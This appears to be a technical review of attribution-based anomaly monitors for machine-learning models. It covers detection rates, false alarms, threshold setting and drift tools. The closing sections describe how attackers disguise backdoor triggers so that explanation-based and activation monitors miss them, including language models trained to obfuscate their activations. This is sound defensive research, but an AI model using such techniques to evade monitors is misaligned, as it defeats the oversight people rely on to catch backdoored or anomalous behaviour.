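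One practical advantage of attributions was that some methods depended less on the choice of layer, which helps because an engineer with no examples of the anomaly can't test which layer works best. Activations had a clearer lead when detectors could also use statistics from the whole test batch. On Mistral, the best reported offline detector averaged 0.936 with activations and 0.840 with plain attributions.

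The effects of attention heads may also have been the wrong ones to measure. To find out which connections switch the model between Alice and Bob, EleutherAI used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect that one component has through another. If $o_A$ is the normal output of component A, $o_A'$ is its replacement and $i_B$ is the input to component B, the estimate is

$$\Delta S = (o_A - o_A')^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial i_B}$$

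In this version, a positive result means the normal output gives a higher $S$ than the replacement does. EleutherAI swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the character, Alice or Bob. On several tasks, a connection between two late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, appeared to play a large part in the switch. A detector that patches only attention heads could not have found this connection. The search required matching examples of Alice and Bob, so it can't serve as an anomaly detector.

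EleutherAI has since made this line of work a lower priority until there is a substantially new approach. Johnston and colleagues say the methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

### From lists to graphs

An attribution can also record how the parts of a model influence one another. An attribution graph has a node for each input token, each active internal feature and each possible output, and weighted links showing how much one node contributes to another. A model could base two answers on the same words but combine them through different steps. The scores for each word might then be identical, but the graphs would differ.

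Researchers build such graphs by first replacing the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate a layer while using only a few active features at a time, and ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. The effect of one feature on another is then approximately linear when the attention patterns are held fixed. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to another feature, the link between them has a weight of 1. This weight is again gradient times input, applied to a connection inside the model.

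In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to detect mistakes. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems step by step and built a graph for each step. After removing weak nodes and links, they summarised each graph with measures such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of the links. They then trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell right steps from wrong ones.

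The table compares the graph classifier with the best of ten other methods, which used the model's confidence or activations. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems. The last two columns give the false positive rate when a method catches 95% of the wrong steps.

| Problems | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, graphs | False positives, best other method | False positives, graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
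| True-or-false logic | 0.588 | 0.759 | 88% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 63% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 86% | 80% |

Here the graphs clearly beat the activation methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. On arithmetic, two probes trained on the average activation of each step had AUROCs of only 0.54, while the graph classifier reached 0.925. The shape of the graph contributed little to this result. Removing the measures of shape lowered the AUROC only to 0.909, while removing the statistics on the features' activations and influence lowered it to 0.883. The classifier also used the model's output probability, so it did not rely on attributions alone.

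In one case, Zhao and colleagues traced an error to a specific feature. When solving 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was highly active. After the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added 7 before multiplying and reached the right answer, 147. This shows that the feature influenced the mistake, but one example is not enough to tell how often such a repair would work.

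### A wrong answer may have an ordinary explanation

A classifier trained on known errors learns what wrong steps look like, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on trusted cases and has to flag whatever departs from them. Labels help a great deal when the same errors recur, but much less when the errors are unfamiliar. When Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on arithmetic and tested it on GSM8K, its AUROC was only 0.57. When they trained it on true-or-false logic instead, the AUROC fell to 0.44. Training on all three kinds of problems restored good results, but an engineer would need to know in advance which kinds to include.

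An anomaly detector would not need those labels, but it might miss many wrong steps because they look like ordinary computations. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph measures for GSM8K in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones.

Suppose a graph measure is normally distributed around 0 for both correct and wrong steps, with a standard deviation of 3 for correct steps and 1 for wrong ones. An outlier detector that scores steps by their distance from 0 would have an AUROC of only 0.20, because wrong steps are usually closer to 0. A classifier trained on labelled steps could learn to flag values near 0 and reach 0.80. The plot leaves out most of the information in the graphs, so an outlier detector could do better with the full set of measures, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

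Anomalies also differ from errors. A model can make a mistake through the process it normally uses, and a perfect anomaly detector could let that mistake pass. It can also reach a correct answer through a faulty rule, as Bob often does, and even a detector that finds every mistake would miss these lucky answers.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. The graphs for wrong answers were more fragmented than those for correct answers, with information passing through shorter chains and a few nodes dominating.

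Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on 250 correct and 250 wrong answers from each of three question collections. On average, it was 11.53% more accurate than asking the language model whether its own answer was right. That is a weak baseline, because the language model had not learned from the labelled answers. Comparing the classifier with one trained on activations with the same labels would have shown whether the graphs improved accuracy.

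Guo and colleagues also used this finding to change the model's behaviour. They strengthened the attention among the words of the question in early layers, weakened attention to the retrieved text there, and kept the question influential in later layers. On questions that came with both helpful and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This supports the idea that wrong answers resulted partly from neglecting the question, but the adjustment applied to every answer and did not require a monitor to flag any.

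*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes an error with a more obviously strange explanation. On a mathematics problem, the model preferred a wrong token mainly because of internal biases, especially the effect of the marker at the start of the text, while the reasoning in the prompt contributed very little. A monitor could flag this pattern if it were rare among correct answers, but a single example does not show how rare it is.

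Other errors leave no such trace. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines a diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. The model had to follow a chain of facts to the right answer while ignoring irrelevant facts. Attribution identified the relevant chain with nearly equal precision in 286 correct answers and 69 wrong ones. A monitor that checked only which facts the model relied on would not have flagged the wrong answers as unusual.

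These graphs are also much harder to produce than the estimates from attribution patching, because they require training a transcoder for every layer, then building and analysing a separate graph for each step. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for routine checking and present it mainly as a way to study why reasoning fails.

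## How many false alarms would such a monitor raise?

At the thresholds researchers have used so far, a monitor that judges single decisions would probably raise tens or hundreds of thousands of false alarms per million ordinary requests. Few papers report this number, and most report an AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, but an operator has to choose one.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1% of normal requests score above every anomaly and the other 99% score below every anomaly. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one anomaly also flags that 1% of normal requests, or 10,000 in every million.

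### From AUROC to the share of anomalies caught

To convert an AUROC into a detection rate, we have to assume something about the shape of the scores. As an illustration, let normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{share caught} = \Phi(d - z)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $z$ is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the normal average. A false positive rate of 5% requires $z = 1.64$, and a rate of 1% requires $z = 2.33$.

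An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to $d = 1.47$. This puts the threshold for a 5% false positive rate above the centre of the anomalous scores, so the detector misses more than half of the anomalies.

| AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 43% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

The better detectors for the quirky Mistral model had average AUROCs of about 0.85, so the first row is a rough guide to how they could perform in deployment.

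The table can be too optimistic because real scores may not follow bell curves. For ML-LOO's hardest case, with an AUROC of 0.958, the formula predicts that the detector catches 55% of altered images at a 1% false positive rate, but Yang and colleagues measured 7%. For their easiest case, the formula predicts 91% and they measured 86%. At low false positive rates, the detection rate depends on the few normal cases with the most extreme scores, which hardly affect the AUROC.

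### When anomalies are rare

Even when a monitor has a good detection rate, almost all of its alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of a million requests are anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies at a 5% false positive rate. It raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so one alarm in 527 is real. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need more than 100 eight-hour days to check them all.

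If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are anomalous, $t$ the share of anomalies caught and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. If the scores followed bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch only 21 of the 100 anomalies at that rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.999 would catch 74.

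This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because anomalies are common in them. For CIFAR-10, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on 5,000 clean images and 4,500 with a trigger. On those images, a detector with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate would raise 4,275 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 94% of its alarms would be real.

Small test sets also can't show whether a false positive rate is low enough. The same researchers report near-perfect AUROCs for language models, but they used only 313 clean prompts and 313 triggered ones. Even if the detector flagged none of the clean prompts, its true false positive rate could plausibly be almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 false alarms per million clean prompts, which would overwhelm its operators.

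### The rates that papers report

The table below lists false-positive figures from recent papers on explanation-based detectors. Some figures are inferred from a threshold or a rating because the researchers did not report the rate directly.

| Detector | False positive rate | False alarms per million normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-attention score (Das and colleagues) | About 5%, from the threshold | 50,000 |
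| The same score on ALBERT | About 35%, from the threshold | 350,000 |
| Graph classifier, arithmetic (Zhao and colleagues) | 37% | 370,000 |
| Graph classifier, logic and school mathematics | 79–80% | About 800,000 |
| AmI, worst setting (Ma and Ye's re-test) | 92% | 920,000 |
| Class-wise concordance (Lyons Keenan and colleagues) | Up to about 16%, from the rating | Up to 160,000 |

Each detector had a different task, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Zhao and colleagues set their threshold to catch 95% of wrong reasoning steps, which are far more common than backdoor triggers. The figure for class-wise concordance is an upper limit for a model that is 90% accurate, and the actual rate may be much lower. Still, none of these results comes close to demonstrating a rate as low as 1 in 10,000.

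### Setting the threshold

In deployment, an operator has to set the threshold without knowing which cases are anomalous. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. One is to score the trusted set and choose the threshold that flags a certain share of it, such as 5%. The other is to adjust the threshold continually, using running statistics of the scores from live traffic.

The first approach needs trusted cases that the detector has not used. A Mahalanobis detector, for example, tends to give lower scores to the points it used to calculate the mean and covariance. A threshold based on those points would be too low, and the detector would flag too many new cases.

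A strict threshold also needs many trusted cases. If an engineer sets it at the highest of $n$ trusted scores, a new normal case will exceed it with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is about 2% for 50 trusted cases and 0.3% for 313. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 trusted cases. Fifty trusted images were enough to give class-wise correlation a high AUROC, but they are far too few to set a threshold that rarely raises false alarms.

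Running statistics adapt when ordinary traffic changes, but they can also adapt to anomalies. A monitor that always flags the highest 1% of recent scores raises 10,000 alarms per million requests, even if every request is normal. If an attacker starts using a trigger in 5% of requests, the monitor still flags only 1% of requests and misses at least four fifths of the triggered ones.

### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

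On BackdoorBench, Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead used the labels to choose the threshold that gave each detector its highest Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER).

A simple example shows how this inflates results. Suppose scores average 0 for clean images and 1.5 for images with a certain trigger, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model is always right on clean images and the trigger always works. The best threshold for DER is 0.75, halfway between the averages. It catches 77% of triggered images and flags 23% of clean ones, for a DER of 0.77. An engineer who set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted images would catch 44% of triggered ones, for a DER of 0.70.

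The example also shows that choosing a threshold by DER gives the wrong one when attacks are rare. DER gives similar weight to blocking triggered images and accepting clean ones, as if the two kinds of image were equally common. If one image in 10,000 had a trigger, flagging 23% of clean images would raise about 2,300 false alarms for every triggered image.

The researchers also gave this advantage to the two rival detectors, STRIP and TeCo. TeCo checks how predictions respond to corrupted versions of an image. The lead over these two detectors is therefore more informative than the lead over the methods that repair a model, whose published results used default settings.

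### When ordinary data change

A threshold set on trusted data keeps its false positive rate only while new normal cases resemble the trusted ones. Johnston and colleagues deliberately broke this condition in their experiments by using easy questions as the trusted set and hard ones as the test set. In one dataset, about city populations, the correct answer to Alice's questions also changed from always "true" in the trusted set to always "false" in the test set.

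AUROC can hide the effect of such a change, because it measures how well the scores separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's and doesn't measure how far both have moved from the trusted set. Suppose Alice's easy questions have an average score of 0, her hard questions average 2 and Bob's hard questions average 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC on the hard questions is 0.92. But a threshold of 1.64, set to flag 5% of the easy questions, flags 99% of Bob's hard questions and 64% of Alice's.

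Adding some hard questions to the trusted set could reduce false alarms, but someone would have to establish that the model answered them in the normal way. The monitor is meant for cases where people can't easily check that.

### A fast monitor first, a slow one second

To save computation, Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor first and their own detector second. This arrangement could also reduce false alarms.

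Suppose again that 100 of a million requests are anomalies. Both monitors catch 95% of anomalies, but the first flags 10% of normal requests and the second flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Days of H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 95 | 99,990 | 1 |
| Second only | 95 | 9,999 | 139 |
| First, then second | 90 | 1,000 | 15 |

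The processor times are based on the speeds measured for Gemma 2 2B. Combining the monitors cuts the false alarms to a tenth of the second monitor's total and saves most of the computation, but misses five more anomalies. About one in 12 of the remaining alarms is real, a rate that a human reviewer could probably handle.

The reduction in false alarms depends on the assumption that the two monitors' false alarms are independent. A harmless request in a rare language might look strange to both. In the worst case, the first monitor flags every normal request that the second would flag, so 9,999 false alarms remain and combining the monitors only saves computation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect their detector to complement activation monitors because it doesn't use activations, but they leave measuring the overlap between the two kinds of score to later work.

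### Attribution drift in commercial tools

Commercial tools avoid the base-rate problem by monitoring averages over many decisions. They check for attribution drift, a change in how much a model relies on each feature. This makes sense for tasks such as fraud detection and lending, where the correct answers may arrive days, weeks or months after the prediction, according to Google Cloud.

Amazon's tool, SageMaker Clarify, compares the ranking of features in live data with their ranking in the training data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* defines the score, called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), as

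$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature that ranks $i$-th in the training data, $f'_i$ is the one that ranks $i$-th in live data, and $a$ is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and the tool raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

AWS illustrates this with a hypothetical college admissions model. Its training attributions are 0.70 for the SAT (an entrance exam), 0.50 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. In live data the order is reversed, which gives a score of 0.69. The table includes some other orders.

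| Order in live data | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, GPA, class rank | 1.00 | No |
| SAT, class rank, GPA | 0.94 | No |
| GPA, SAT, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| GPA, class rank, SAT | 0.85 | Yes |
| Class rank, GPA, SAT | 0.69 | Yes |

The formula avoids one kind of false alarm. If three features have nearly equal attributions, small fluctuations can reverse their order, but the score stays close to 1. However, the formula uses live data only to order the features, so if the live attributions became 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, the score would still be 1 even though the model would be relying on class rank almost as much as on the SAT. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* says that the check evaluates all the attributions together, so the log entry for an alert doesn't identify the feature responsible.

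Google's Vertex AI instead tracks each feature separately. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes how the monitor compares live attributions with those from the training data or with earlier live ones. The monitor handles only tabular models and runs once a day by default. The guide gives a default alert threshold of 0.3 per feature, measured as a statistical distance from the baseline. An example in Google Cloud's programming reference sets attribution thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02. An operator can't tell from these values how many false alerts to expect.

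Checking each feature separately also makes a false alert more likely. If each of 50 independent features has a 1% chance of a false alert per day, the daily chance of at least one is 39%. Google Cloud suggests adding up the attributions of related features and monitoring the total, which reduces the number of checks.

Many alerts will be correct but harmless, because the attributions really have changed but nobody has planted a backdoor. Google Cloud's list of common causes includes seasonal changes in customers, new logging formats and updates to another model that supplies a feature.

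Averages also hide rare anomalies. If class rank normally has an attribution of 0.05 and jumps to 0.70 in 100 out of a million decisions, its average attribution rises only to 0.050065. Drift monitoring raises few false alarms partly because it isn't used for the harder task of judging single decisions.

Both companies are withdrawing from this kind of managed service. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, and its *Clarify availability change* advises them to compute attributions with the open-source SHAP library. Google Cloud will shut down Vertex Explainable AI, which its attribution monitoring requires, on 16 March 2027, and also points users to open-source libraries. Neither company gives a reason, so the closures are not evidence that the alerts were useless.

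### Does monitoring attributions reduce false alarms?

Testing attributions instead of inputs can reduce false alarms on whole batches of data, because attributions leave out changes that don't affect the model. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on three independent features, of which only the first two affected the target. They then shifted the third by one standard deviation. With 50,000 samples, a test on the inputs flagged the shift, while tests on the predictions and the Shapley values did not.

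They combined this with their earlier test, in which only the correlation between two features changed, to compare several kinds of monitor.

| What the monitor compares | Detects the changed correlation | Ignores the unused feature | Identifies the features responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input separately | No | No | No |
| All inputs together | Yes | No | No |
| Predictions | Yes | Yes | No |
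| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monitoring predictions did better here than one might expect, but attributions had the advantage of showing which features had changed and responding more strongly as the correlation grew.

The benefit for unused features can disappear if their weights are not exactly zero. Suppose a linear model gives an irrelevant feature a weight of 0.001. If the feature's inputs shift by one standard deviation, its attributions also shift by one standard deviation, even though they are tiny. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions and is unaffected by rescaling both. The test would therefore raise the same alarm on that feature's attributions as on its raw inputs. An engineer can avoid this by requiring a minimum change in the size of the attribution as well as a low p-value.

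Large samples make such a minimum even more important. With 50,000 cases on each side, this test can detect a shift as small as about 2% of a standard deviation. Live data will almost always differ from training data by that much, so an alarm based on the p-value alone would go off constantly.

An attribution alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. In the example where two features swap ranges and the model adds them, Mougan Navarro specifies that the true target is still their sum, so the model remains as accurate as before although all its attributions have changed. The alarm is false if the monitor is meant to track accuracy, but correct if it is meant to track the model's reasons.

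Mougan and colleagues also tried their method on census data. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who commuted for more than 20 minutes, then compared its attributions on that data with its attributions on 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. The attributions for California changed least and those for Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in how the model used citizenship status. This ordering is plausible, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. The method also can't detect a change in how the features relate to the correct answer, because detecting one requires new labelled data.

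## Can explanations be manipulated to hide an anomaly?

Explanations can be manipulated, often with almost no visible effect on what the model does. An attacker can alter either the input or the model, and a defence that works against one may fail against the other.

*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's 2024 survey of attacks on explanations and defences against them, also covers attackers who control the whole system. Such an attacker could show explanations from a different, more innocent-looking model. An engineer can avoid this problem by computing the attributions directly on the deployed model. The survey sorts attacks by what they change, which largely determines how they would affect a monitor.

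| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Likely effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Missed anomaly |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | Missed anomaly, if the new explanation looks normal |
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | False alarm |

An attacker could also alter many harmless inputs so that their explanations look strange, and hide one real anomaly among the false alarms.

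### Why a small change to the input can matter

The toy horse classifier took the larger of two signals. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the output at (1, 0.99) is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the attribution is entirely to $x_1$. At (0.99, 1) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1). The attribution switches completely from $x_1$ to $x_2$, even though the two inputs are only 0.014 apart.

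In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) found that a barely visible change to an image could replace its relevance map with an unrelated one while the network's output stayed nearly constant. They showed this in real networks for six attribution methods.

They explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each input is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. In the example, the surface is a line with a right-angled corner.

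The corners come from the function $\max(0, z)$, which many image networks apply at every neuron. Softplus is a rounded version of it:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

A large $\beta$ gives an almost sharp corner and a small one gives a gentle curve. Let $n$ be the gradient divided by its length, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

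$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path from $p_0$ to $p$ along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The proof bounds how fast the gradient can change. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so the second derivatives of the whole network grow at most in proportion to $\beta$. Dividing them by the length of the gradient, which must not come too close to zero, bounds the curvature. Adding up the curvature along the path then bounds how far the gradient can turn.

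Rounding the corner in $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows the effect. The two inputs still have equal outputs at every $\beta$, and the largest curvature is about $0.71\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) | Change in $n$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | None |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
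| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bound is much less useful as a guarantee for a large network, because $C$ contains products of the sizes of the weight matrices in all the layers and can become very large. The path along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight-line distance between two inputs, so two nearly identical images may still have very different explanations.

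### Smoothing and what it costs

Dombrowski and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and using a copy with softplus activations only to compute explanations. They found that a softplus parameter $\beta$ of around 1 worked well, and that lowering $\beta$ restored the original relevance maps of manipulated images.

Averaging has almost the same effect. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. If the noise in the example is much larger than 0.01, about half of the noisy copies land on each side of the corner, so the average is close to (0.5, 0.5) at both inputs. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network. More noise corresponds to a smaller $\beta$, and so to a tighter bound. In deeper networks, the two methods'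 maps only looked similar. SmoothGrad is also slower, because it typically needs 10 to 50 runs of the model, while the softplus copy needs one.

Smoothing can also blur the anomaly a monitor is looking for. In the toy horse classifier, image B stood out before smoothing because the tag scored 0.85 there and zero on every trusted image. With $\beta = 20$, the tag scores 0.62 for image B and 0.08 for a trusted image with signals of 0.8 and 0.7. With more smoothing, at $\beta = 1$, the scores are 0.44 and 0.33, and image B hardly stands out. The engineer therefore has to smooth enough to remove the corners but not so much that different strategies look alike.

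Noppel and Wressnegger object more generally that no single definition of robustness protects against every attacker's goal. Most definitions require similar inputs to have similar explanations, which helps an attacker who changes the prediction and wants the explanation to stay normal. A defender could instead require the explanation to change whenever the predicted class does, but that would suit an attacker who wants to change both as much as possible.

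It is also debatable whether an unstable attribution is wrong. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so a weakness of the network can be mistaken for a flaw in the attribution method. In the example, the gradient correctly shows that the output depends on $x_1$ on one side of the corner and on $x_2$ on the other. Shapley values split the credit as they did for image B and barely change, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

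### Guarantees against small changes

More recently, researchers have tried to prove that an attribution will not change. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) present the first way to certify individual pixels for any attribution method, even one that treats the model as a black box. They reduce each relevance map to a record of which pixels are important, then smooth the result over noisy copies of the image. They report robust and faithful maps for 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models.

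The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which works like a vote. Suppose a pixel gets the same label in a share $p$ of the noisy copies, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. In the standard version of the method, no change to the image shorter than

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32.

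That covers faint noise across an image but not a typical visible trigger. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, turning a 3 × 3 pixel patch from black to white changes 27 values by 1 each, a distance of 5.2. The certificate also applies to only one model, so it does not help if the attacker supplied a model whose explanations are already misleading.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes gradient-based attributions as intrinsically fragile. Its research directions still include designing stable attributions and certifying limits on how much attributions can change.

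Formal explanations offer another kind of guarantee. *FAME* (2026) searches for a set of features sufficient for the prediction, meaning the prediction provably won't change as long as those features stay fixed and the others vary only within set limits. An explanation is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee.

Even a correct proof can leave out the anomaly. Suppose the toy classifier answers "horse" when its output is above 0.75. For image B, fixing the horse signal at 0.8 guarantees the answer, and so does fixing the tag at 0.85. Both are minimal explanations, so a monitor that received only the first would miss the tag. Proofs are also difficult for large models. *FAME* notes that the provably safe regions on ImageNet may span only a few pixels, even for robustly trained models.

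Adversarial training can make explanations more stable in practice, but it doesn't prove that they are stable. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network with Grad-CAM maps. Ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't use explanations, made the maps much harder to manipulate. Versions that also trained on manipulated explanations took six to seven times as long.

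Noppel also warns against rewarding stability alone. A network that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable, but its explanations would be useless. The new versions therefore also keep the maps of clean images close to those of the original network.

### When the attacker changes the model

A changed model can give misleading explanations for ordinary inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows that a model's behaviour on the data leaves much of its gradient undetermined.

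Suppose all the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$. The models $f = x_1$ and $\tilde f = x_1 + c\,x_2$ then make the same predictions on all the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, $c$). If $c$ is 1,000, the second model appears to depend almost entirely on a feature that never varies.

Gradient times input avoids the problem on this line only because $x_2$ is zero there. If the data instead lie on the line $x_2 = x_1$, the models $x_1$ and $x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$ agree on all the data, but at (1, 1) gradient times input gives (1, 0) for the first and $(1 + c, -c)$ for the second.

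Images are thought to fill only a thin, curved sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. If the sheet has $d$ dimensions and the full space has $D$, training determines the gradient in only $d$ directions. Anders and colleagues prove that for any target explanation, suitably rescaled, there is a model that gives the same outputs on all the data and matches the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. For images with 3,072 values that vary in only 30 directions, the error would be at most about 0.01. They confirmed on image classifiers that explanations can be made misleading in this way while the outputs stay almost unchanged.

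This could easily fool a person who reads the explanations. It could also distort a comparison between models, and even two honestly trained networks may differ in the directions that training does not constrain. An outlier detector is less affected, because it compares a model's explanations with others from the same model. In the first example, every trusted case and every ordinary new case has the gradient (1, $c$), so none stands out. To evade the detector, an attacker has to make the explanations of anomalous inputs resemble those of trusted ones.

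### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Two models that agree on all the data must also change at the same rate along the data. Anders and colleagues therefore keep only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which the data vary. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 along the sheet, the projection is

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^\top, \qquad P\,\nabla f = P\,\nabla \tilde f$$

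On the line $x_2 = 0$, the only such direction is (1, 0), so both gradients become (1, 0). On the line $x_2 = x_1$, the direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, and both become (0.5, 0.5). In this second case, the projection can't reveal which feature the model uses, because the two features are always equal in the data.

In practice, the engineer has to estimate the directions for each input. One way is to fit a flat surface through the input's nearest neighbours in the training set. This worked for small pictures of digits and clothes, but the neighbours in CIFAR-10 were too far apart, so Anders and colleagues trained an autoencoder and used the directions in which its reconstructions varied most. That took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging, and leave applications to language for later work.

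The projection has a more serious drawback for detecting backdoors. Suppose $x_2$ is a trigger that is zero in all the trusted data. The model $x_1 + c\,x_2$ then has a backdoor, and its gradient of (1, $c$) reveals it. Projecting onto the trusted data's directions gives (1, 0), the same as for a clean model. The projection removes misleading scores for directions in which the trusted data never vary, but it also removes the score for a new trigger, which lies in one of those directions. It is therefore better suited to detecting shortcuts, such as a source tag that appears on only some of the training images.

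### Attackers who know the defence

Noppel describes backdoored image classifiers whose relevance maps look normal even when the trigger is present, which is the kind of disguise that matters most to a monitor. Februus, a defence that cuts out the most relevant region of an image, reduced the success rate of ordinary backdoors from 100% to 6%, but the disguised backdoors still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

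Activation monitors can also be fooled. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta, 2025) found that language models can learn to disguise their activations from monitors that score each token separately, but more holistic monitors still worked.

A defence that works on existing disguises may fail once attackers plan for it. The table shows how defences performed in tests against attackers who had planned for them.

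| Defence | Attacker changes | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus copy or SmoothGrad | Input | Dombrowski and colleagues | Substantially harder to manipulate |
| SmoothGrad | Model | Noppel | Disguise fully effective again |
| Projection onto the data | Model | Anders and colleagues | Considerably harder to manipulate |
| Three attribution methods at once | Model | Noppel | One model disguised all three |

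The results for smoothing differ because the attackers had different capabilities. Smoothing limits how much the explanation can change between neighbouring inputs, which restricts an attacker who can only alter the input slightly. But an attacker who trains the model can choose what the smoothed explanation will look like. In Noppel's tests, SmoothGrad slightly weakened a disguise designed for plain gradients, but lost that advantage once the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training.

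Adding noise to the inputs to break the trigger did not work either. The model's accuracy on clean images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the backdoor kept working up to about 2.5.

Using several attribution methods helps if the attacker has not prepared for all of them. Disguises aimed at one method generally did not carry over to others, except between Grad-CAM and a closely related method. An engineer could therefore choose a method at random for each decision. Suppose there are five methods, the attacker has disguised the trigger against three, and either of the other two would always expose it. Each triggered input then has a 40% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of five triggered inputs is 92%. This defense fails if the attacker covers every method, and Noppel's model with three disguises shows that covering several is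 feasible. Disguised models have also fooled SHAP, so adding a black-box method does not guarantee detection.

Keeping the model's weights secret may help against altered inputs. Noppel ran images with disguised explanations on two other networks of the same design, and the disguises no longer worked. An attacker who can download the model doesn't face this obstacle.

If an attacker has changed the model, some defences modify the network after delivery. One replaces the network's normalisation layers, but Noppel considers it an open question whether this would work against an attacker who expected it. It is also unclear whether the usual methods for removing backdoors would remove disguised explanations.

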